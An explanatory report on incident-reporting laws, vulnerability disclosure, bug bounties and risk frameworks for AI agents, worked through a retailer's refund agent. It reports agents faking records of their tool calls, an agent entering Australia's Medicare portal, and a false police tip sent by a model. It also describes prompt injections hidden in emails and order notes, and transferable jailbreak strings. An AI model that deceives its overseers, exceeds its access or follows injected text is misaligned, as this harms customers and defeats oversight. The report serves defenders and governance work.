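California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which take an enormous amount of computing power to train, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises. The law reserves this term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
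3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar duty with a shorter limit. The table puts the rules side by side.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
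|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | December 2027 or August 2028, on the likeliest reading |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
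| Code of practice | Providers that signed | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | August 2025, alongside Article 55 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
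| NIS2 | Company whose service suffers a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National response team or authority | October 2024, through national laws |

None of these rules covers the refund agent. It isn't high-risk, the retailer didn't develop the model, and a shop that sells only its own goods is generally outside NIS2. But if the agent leaks personal data of customers in the EU, the retailer must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours under data protection law, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, the retailer must tell them as well. Three wrong refunds without a leak would trigger none of these duties.

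Working out which reporting rules apply to an incident takes time, and a company with a 24-hour deadline has little. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) recommend listing in advance which rules could apply to each AI system. They allow 30 days for a first version of the list and other groundwork, such as an inventory. The list should also include DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience for financial companies.

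### One break-in, several deadlines

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the rules differ. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The dates below are derived from the rules and are not known filing dates for either company.

| Rule | Does it cover the break-in? | Clock starts | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, for Hugging Face | If the company is within its scope and the damage was significant | 13 July at the latest | Warning on 14 July, notification on 16 July |
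| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Doubtful | 20 July | 23 July |
| Code of practice, for OpenAI | Probably, as a serious cyberattack | 20 July | 25 July |
| SB 53, for OpenAI | Doubtful | 20 July | 4 August |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because this wasn't a high-risk system | None | None |

It is uncertain whether the code applies, because the act regulates models on the market. Two models were involved, and OpenAI sells only one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the smaller role.

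Under SB 53, only the fourth kind of incident could fit, since nobody was injured. Some agents faked records of their tool calls in a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. To qualify, the faking must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A company that decides the risk is unchanged files no report, so the state may never learn that the company had to make that judgement.

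For the break-in, 20 July is the better date from which to count the reporting deadlines. One could also count from 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, but the harm to Hugging Face hadn't happened yet.

In this case the deadlines would have made little difference to the public, because OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, one day after it made the connection. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection, while nobody knew whose agents they were.

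### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before the discovery, depending on when in August it came. The remaining 10 to 40 days passed between the discovery and OpenAI's notice to Australia. If OpenAI had told Australia within 72 hours of the discovery, the notice would have come 7 to 37 days earlier. This would have been worthwhile, but better monitoring could have saved more time.

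The AI-specific duties in the first table require developers to report to the authorities that supervise them. None requires a developer to notify a foreign agency whose system its agent has entered. The voluntary Key Practices recommend that developers notify everyone affected, but that guidance came out five weeks after Australia got its notice.

A late notice can also arrive after the evidence has been deleted. In the TechRadar opinion piece, the Mitiga co-founder points out that companies often keep logs for 90 days. An organisation that did this and was notified after 84 days would have six days to save the records. He also mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days.

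He advises companies to keep account and access-token logs longer and to include a duty to notify in every contract with an agent vendor. A contract helps only between companies that do business with each other. Anyone else's agent could reach the retailer's server, so the retailer also needs a public security address that someone reads every day.

### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. By 30 October 2026 it contained 59 incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

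The disclosures also left out much of what another company would need to learn from them. Only 24% (about 14 of the 59) fully explained the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) identified the exact model and version. Manifold found that 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-up, such as system prompts and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete.

The vendor chose which incidents and details to count, and it benefits if customers worry about agents. The ledger also can't include incidents that companies never disclosed, so the true delay across all incidents may be longer. The 70 days, like the 84 days in the Medicare case, are counted from the agent's first action, so they don't measure how long companies kept quiet about known incidents. A company that found a year-old incident in its old transcripts and published it immediately would raise the median, even though it had done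 the right thing. Recording the date of discovery as well would help distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure.

A company may have good reason to leave some details out of an incident report. Publishing a full system prompt, for example, may help the next attacker. Withholding the model's version is harder to justify, because customers need it to tell whether they use the affected model.

### Sharing details with other defenders

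The January 2025 playbook of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative describes how US companies can voluntarily report attacks on their AI systems to CISA. A company can explain how staff detected the attack, which systems are affected and what the attacker did. CISA can then combine this with other reports and warn companies that might be attacked next. Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely recipients may share the information, with labels that run from red (only the named recipients) to clear (anyone).

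A US law from 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing such information. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so a company's lawyers should check that the law is in force before relying on it.

Large developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the NIST slides, its channel covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum plays no part in mandatory reporting, which may encourage members to be open with each other, but also means a regulator can't count on hearing what they share.

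The retailer isn't a member of such a forum, but it can send the hidden sentence to its model provider, its email filter's vendor and CISA after removing customers' details. It should include the formatting that hid the sentence, because a filter that matches only the words will miss a reworded version.

### How an outside researcher reports a flaw

The retailer may also learn of a flaw before anyone exploits it. Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence in an order note makes the refund agent reveal another customer's order. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately, the retailer fixes it, and both publish afterwards.

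To receive vulnerability reports, a company needs a published scope and a contact point, ideally an address in a small text file at a standard place on its website. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) recommends that every company have a disclosure policy that defines permitted tests, forbidden conduct, the channel for reports, legal protection and a timetable. Companies need a policy even if they run no public programme, because AI tools find flaws quickly and the number of unsolicited reports is already rising.

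Researchers need legal protection because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. A researcher who reads one stranger's order to prove a flaw is real may have broken the Act. In a safe-harbour clause, a company promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith. The article advises companies to keep all correspondence and logs, check whether the researcher copied data, and avoid reflexive legal threats, which discourage honest reports.

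A safe harbour binds only the company that grants it. A retailer can permit researchers to attack its refund agent, but their messages also go to the underlying model, whose provider may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards and may close the researchers' accounts. The retailer can offer a test copy of the agent with invented customers and ask the provider to approve the tests.

In conventional software, researchers often give the supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A single deadline suits AI flaws less well, because a retailer can add a missing access check in a week, while a provider that has to retrain a large model may need months. A better arrangement would set an early deadline for temporary protection, such as a filter or a narrower permission, and a later one for the lasting repair.

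### Flaws that many models share

Coordination gets harder when a flaw affects more than one company's models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used downloadable models to compute strings of characters that make a model answer harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, although the researchers had no access to those models' weights.

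A researcher who discovers an attack that affects several providers has to find contacts at each one and agree with them on a disclosure date. A provider that publishes early exposes the others, but if they all wait for the slowest, the other providers' users stay uninformed for longer than necessary. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so some copies will stay vulnerable whatever the providers agree.

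*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and file standard reports that identify the system's version and explain how to reproduce the flaw. Providers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers. A coordination centre would pass reports on to every developer that might be affected, so that researchers wouldn't have to find them all.

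The proposal uses the word "flaw" because it covers more than security vulnerabilities, including harmful or discriminatory output. This scope fits what outsiders find in models, but it would bring in many more reports, including some disputes about what a model ought to say. The proposed centre would also hold a collection of attacks that still work, which would make it a target. The proposal makes a convincing case that there is a gap, since no single provider can manage a flaw it shares with its competitors. It reports no trial of the centre, so it's unclear how much faster repairs would be.

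### What bug bounties pay for

Existing bounties cover much less than Longpre and colleagues want. Google's AI bounty programme, which started in October 2025, pays for reports of attacks that make a product take a harmful action or leak private data. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content, which users can report through the product. By contrast, a 2025 Anthropic programme paid invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on subjects such as biological weapons.

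OpenAI started a safety bounty in March 2026. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time and excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The threshold saves staff from investigating attacks that worked only by chance, but it also excludes attacks that usually fail but still make money for a fraudster who keeps trying. Bounty operators could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes and base the reward on the harm an attacker could do through repeated attempts.

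Because of these limits, a researcher who finds a discriminatory answer, or a jailbreak that isn't universal, has no paid way to report it at several large companies. Some will publish the flaw on social media instead, where the provider learns of it at the same time as everyone else.

### When to publish

Publishing a vulnerability before a fix is ready lets companies protect themselves sooner, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends largely on whether users can act on the warning.

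A flaw without a workaround is usually better kept private until the repair is ready, because publishing it early can cause more attacks than it prevents. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies use an email connector with a secret flaw, and attackers who have found it hit 1% of unprotected companies a week, or ten victims. After publication, more attackers know about the flaw, and they hit 5% of unprotected companies a week. If 80% of companies switch off the connector, there are again ten victims a week among the remaining 200. Early publication therefore reduces harm if more than 80% switch it off and increases harm if fewer do. The case for waiting is much weaker once attackers are already using the flaw widely, because secrecy then protects few people.

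Microsoft followed this pattern with EchoLeak, disclosing it only after fixing its own servers. If Microsoft had disclosed it earlier, cautious companies could have switched Copilot off, but most companies would probably have kept using it while attackers tried the method.

A company can also publish a warning and a workaround first and withhold the working attack. This is effective when the attack is a long computed string, which nobody can guess from a description. It works less well for an attack in plain language, because a warning that hidden text in an order note can trigger a leak already gives readers most of the information they need.

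Ivanti's security chief told IT Brew that companies may need to notify the users of their software about a flaw before they tell the public. If the retailer's flaw is in a connector that other shops use, the retailer should first tell the connector's developer, who knows which shops use it and can send them the workaround directly.

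## Responsibility and decisions in the company's risk framework

The retailer learns of problems with its refund agent from incidents, tests, audits, its provider and outside researchers. Someone has to decide what to do about each problem and by when. A risk framework is the set of rules a company uses to make these decisions.

Staff enter each finding in a risk register, a list that gives every risk an owner and a repair deadline. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) makes the people who govern a company's AI responsible for keeping this register. The owner estimates the likely harm and compares it with the company's risk tolerance, the amount of harm managers have agreed in advance to accept. If the estimate is higher, the owner must repair the flaw, restrict the agent, postpone the release or ask someone more senior to accept the risk. If nobody acts on an entry by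 its deadline, it goes to the owner's manager.

### NIST's two frameworks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions.

| Function | What NIST asks for | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Clear roles; practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information; backup plans for failures at suppliers | One manager answers for the agent's payments |
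| Map | A description of the system's purpose, setting, outside components and acceptable risk | Refunds of up to $200, with a rented model |
| Measure | Regular tests of security and resilience, partly by people who didn't build the system | Saved attacks after every change |
| Manage | A decision on whether to proceed; a record of the remaining risk; ways to switch the system off, respond and recover | A release decision and a tested switch for the refund key |

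Companies use test results to make decisions under the Manage function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST lets each company set its own risk tolerance. A retailer that set its tolerance at $1 million in losses a month could follow all four of the framework's functions and never repair anything.

A second document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), deals only with cybersecurity. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework and adds advice wherever AI changes something. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

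They advise companies to test a supplier's AI adversarially before using it for defence, and to include suppliers of models and data in their incident plans. Companies should also make sure vulnerability management covers the whole organisation, and set up channels for escalating reports of AI-enabled attacks. Because threats and defences change quickly, managers should review their risk tolerance often.

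Megas and colleagues also want a human to be responsible for the actions of every AI system. For securing AI systems, they give this priority 3, which they call "foundational", but they stress that this doesn't mean low priority. The retailer should assign this responsibility first, because doing so costs almost nothing and every later decision depends on it.

The Profile isn't final. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft that year. It held three working sessions in April and May. On 14 November, NIST's project page, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST was also revising the AI Risk Management Framework in December 2025, according to Megas and colleagues. A company can use both documents as checklists, but it shouldn't write their current wording into a long-term contract.

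### Who may decide

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample matrix of roles in an incident. The accountable person has the final say, and the responsible person does the work.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
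| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The matrix specifies who speaks to the press and who switches off the model, which people otherwise argue about during an incident. But it has no row for accepting the remaining risk or approving a restart. Elsewhere in the framework, the coalition asks for leadership approval at key stages of recovery without saying which leader must give it. The matrix also has no column for the manager whose business depends on the agent, or for the model's provider.

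The engineers are both accountable for the investigation and responsible for carrying it out. If they built the agent, they are investigating their own work and may prefer to blame the model or the attacker. The retailer could make the incident commander accountable for the investigation, or have an engineer from another team check the conclusions.

The coalition presents the matrix as an example to adapt. The retailer's version might look like this:

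| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Anyone on call | The incident commander can withdraw it later |
| Revoke the refund key | Anyone on call | No permission needed; tell the head of customer service by 8:00 |
| Shut the agent down | Incident commander | For one night; after that, the head of customer service decides |
| Accept a remaining risk | Head of customer service up to $500 a month, operations director up to $5,000, chief executive above that | In writing, for at most six months |
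| Approve a restart | The person who may accept the remaining risk | The security lead first confirms the test results |
| Move a repair deadline | The owner's manager | Once per repair |

The dollar limits follow Saul's advice to base authority on business impact. Decisions about harm that is hard to price, such as a leak of customers' addresses, should go to the operations director whatever the estimate.

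The head of customer service benefits when the agent saves staff time and may therefore accept too much risk, while the security lead gets no such benefit and may accept too little. It makes sense for the security lead to state the risk and for the head of customer service to decide whether to accept it, with a low limit on how much risk the head of customer service can accept alone.

### What only the provider can do

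In its framework on shared responsibility, CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers, which run from the business that uses it down to the model's supply chain. Each activity should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI illustrates this with a prompt injection that gets a customer chatbot to reveal personal data:

- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
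- The cloud platform is accountable for isolating its customers from one another, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application's developer is accountable for checking input and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The company that uses the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having an incident plan.

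This is a good way to find out which safeguards failed, because it stops each company from blaming the others. However, although the four parties are accountable for the four safeguards, none is accountable for the loss. Customers will usually hold the company they dealt with responsible. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its bereavement fare policy. The retailer therefore needs one manager who answers for the whole outcome, including the parts the provider controls.

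Naming the provider as accountable in an internal document also doesn't oblige it to do anything; the retailer needs a contract for that. The periods in this table are suggestions.

| Problem | What only the provider can do | What the retailer can do alone | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which model answered | Identify the exact checkpoint | Record the time and request number | A checkpoint identifier with every answer |
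| The agent's action is unexplained | Supply its full reasoning trace and filter logs | Keep prompts, answers and tool calls | Logs kept for 90 days and handed over within two working days |
| The flaw is in the weights | Retrain or withdraw the model | Cut permissions or switch to another tested model | Notice of a confirmed flaw within 72 hours, with a repair date |
| A new version behaves differently | Keep the old version running | Rerun its tests before switching | 30 days' notice, then 90 days of access to the old version |
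| Someone breaks into the provider | Find out which customers are affected | Revoke its own keys | Notice within 24 hours to an address that staff read at night |

Megas and colleagues want vendors of defensive AI tools to disclose what their models and data cover and to promise support during incidents. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's May workshop stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence.

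The log term creates a risk because it puts customers' emails on one more company's servers. The retailer can reduce this risk by replacing names and account numbers with codes before sending the emails to the model.

A small shop has little power to change a large provider's standard terms, but it can compare providers' published terms and favour a provider that lets customers stay on a fixed model version. A contract may bring the shop compensation later, but it doesn't provide a working agent that night. The shop can also keep a second provider's model tested and ready, which roughly doubles the work of testing.

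### One finding from test to audit

Suppose the retailer plans to let the agent send replacement goods from 1 March 2027. A month earlier, its red team finds that hidden text in an email can redirect a parcel to a stranger's address. The attack works in 18 of 600 attempts (3%), and a parcel is worth $150. The security lead expects 200 such emails a month:

200 × 0.03 × $150 = $900 a month

This exceeds the $500 that the head of customer service may accept. The dates and figures that follow are also invented.

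| Date in 2027 | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The tester enters the finding in the register, with the head of customer service as owner | Every confirmed attack gets an owner the same day |
| 5 February | The operations director allows the release if an employee approves every new address, and sets a repair deadline of 7 March | Estimates above $500 a month go to the director |
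| 1 March | The new tool goes into use with the approval step | Without that step, the tool stays off |
| 7 March | The repair is late, and the director extends the deadline to 21 March | One extension, signed by the owner's manager |
| 18 March | The harness now takes addresses only from customers' accounts; 600 new attempts all fail | The repaired version must pass before approval ends |
| 14 April | In an exercise, the person on call discovers that only one engineer can switch off the new tool | Someone on call must be able to stop any tool within 10 minutes |
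| 5 May | After a change in permissions, the person on call switches the tool off in four minutes | A drill must confirm each correction |
| 10 June | An auditor finds that staff didn't repeat this attack after a model update in April | Every saved attack runs again after a model update |

If the 600 failed attempts were independent, the success rate is probably below 0.5%, which corresponds to at most $150 a month. The head of customer service can accept that risk without anyone else's approval. After the auditor's finding, staff reopen the entry and rerun the attack on the new model.

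The least certain number in this calculation is the 200 emails a month, because nobody knows how many fraudsters will try. With an estimate of 100, the loss would be $450 and the finding would not have reached the director. The owner therefore shouldn't choose the estimate. The company should also set a limit that doesn't depend on it, such as the most that an attacker could take in one night.

The exercise on 14 April was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident without touching the real system. The method is cheap and good at revealing missing authority, unclear roles and missing telephone numbers. It can't show whether a switch works, so the retailer added a drill. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends varying the scenarios, inviting business representatives and practising notifications to regulators.

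### Release gates at the developers

A release gate is a condition that a system must meet before a company deploys it. The retailer's gate is a limit on expected losses. Companies that develop the most capable models have to consider much greater harm, and they can't estimate its probability from a few hundred test emails.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if tests show that a model has reached the "High" capability level in a field such as cybersecurity. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development. Test results therefore have definite consequences, but OpenAI sets the levels, runs most of the tests and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

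Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began with a similar structure and a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise and relies more on published risk reports and a safety roadmap. Outsiders can criticise a risk report, and a report can cover dangers that no threshold anticipated. But the link between a bad test result and a decision to stop is now weaker. The change also shows that a company can easily rewrite a condition it set for itself.

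OpenAI made a proposal in September 2026 about safety cases, which are common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer may proceed only if the argument holds, whereas under a threshold it may proceed unless a test shows danger.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that no email can make it pay a new account. The argument is that the refund tool accepts only the card used for the order. The evidence is the code, the failed attacks and the payment company's log. The argument also assumes that the agent has no other tool that can make payments. If someone later gives it one, the assumption becomes false and the approval should lapse. A reviewer can check this assumption without knowing how the model works.

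A safety case for a frontier model is hard to write because some of its claims are about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tested. A skilled author can make a weak argument look complete, so the value of a safety case depends on whether the reviewer is independent and can block the release.

The Key Practices require senior leadership to be satisfied before a restart. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the same condition applies before any training run, evaluation or deployment, after a structured risk assessment. This makes someone senior responsible, but an auditor cannot check whether leaders are "satisfied". A company should write down in advance which results would make its leaders refuse approval.

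### Whether frameworks produce security or paperwork

There is little data on how many companies have an AI incident plan or rehearse one, but some on AI governance more broadly. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. About 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. Of those with a policy, 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff used without permission, so about one organisation in eight (0.37 × 0.34) had both a policy and this check.

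IBM, the sponsor, sells security products. The sample contains only organisations that had a breach, and the data are from 2024 and early 2025. A governance policy also isn't an incident plan. Still, the gap between having a policy and checking whether staff follow it supports the common objection that frameworks produce documents instead of security. Saul shares this worry and dismisses governance that is only "a policy document collecting dust in a wiki".

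Legal incentives can make this worse. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence, although it isn't binding. A company that fears a lawsuit may write an answer for all 106 outcomes mainly to have something to show a court.

But some failures occur because information doesn't reach the person who decides, as happened at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face. A register with an owner and an escalation rule is meant to prevent this. OpenAI already had a written risk framework, so the case is better evidence for clear decision rights than for frameworks in general.

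The retailer can check whether its risk framework has any effect by counting the risk register entries that changed a decision. The register is useful if, for example, 12 of last year's 40 entries led someone to narrow a permission, delay a release or pay for a repair. If none did, either the agent is unusually safe or the risk tolerance is too high. Staff could inflate the count by recording trivial repairs, so an auditor should read a few of the counted entries.

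The amount of paperwork should also fit the company. CoSAI's plan for its framework allows 30 days for assessment, 90 days for implementation and 12 months to reach maturity, which is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of AI systems and several vendors. A shop with one agent can start with a short register, the table of decisions and the provider's emergency number, and rehearse with them before writing anything longer.
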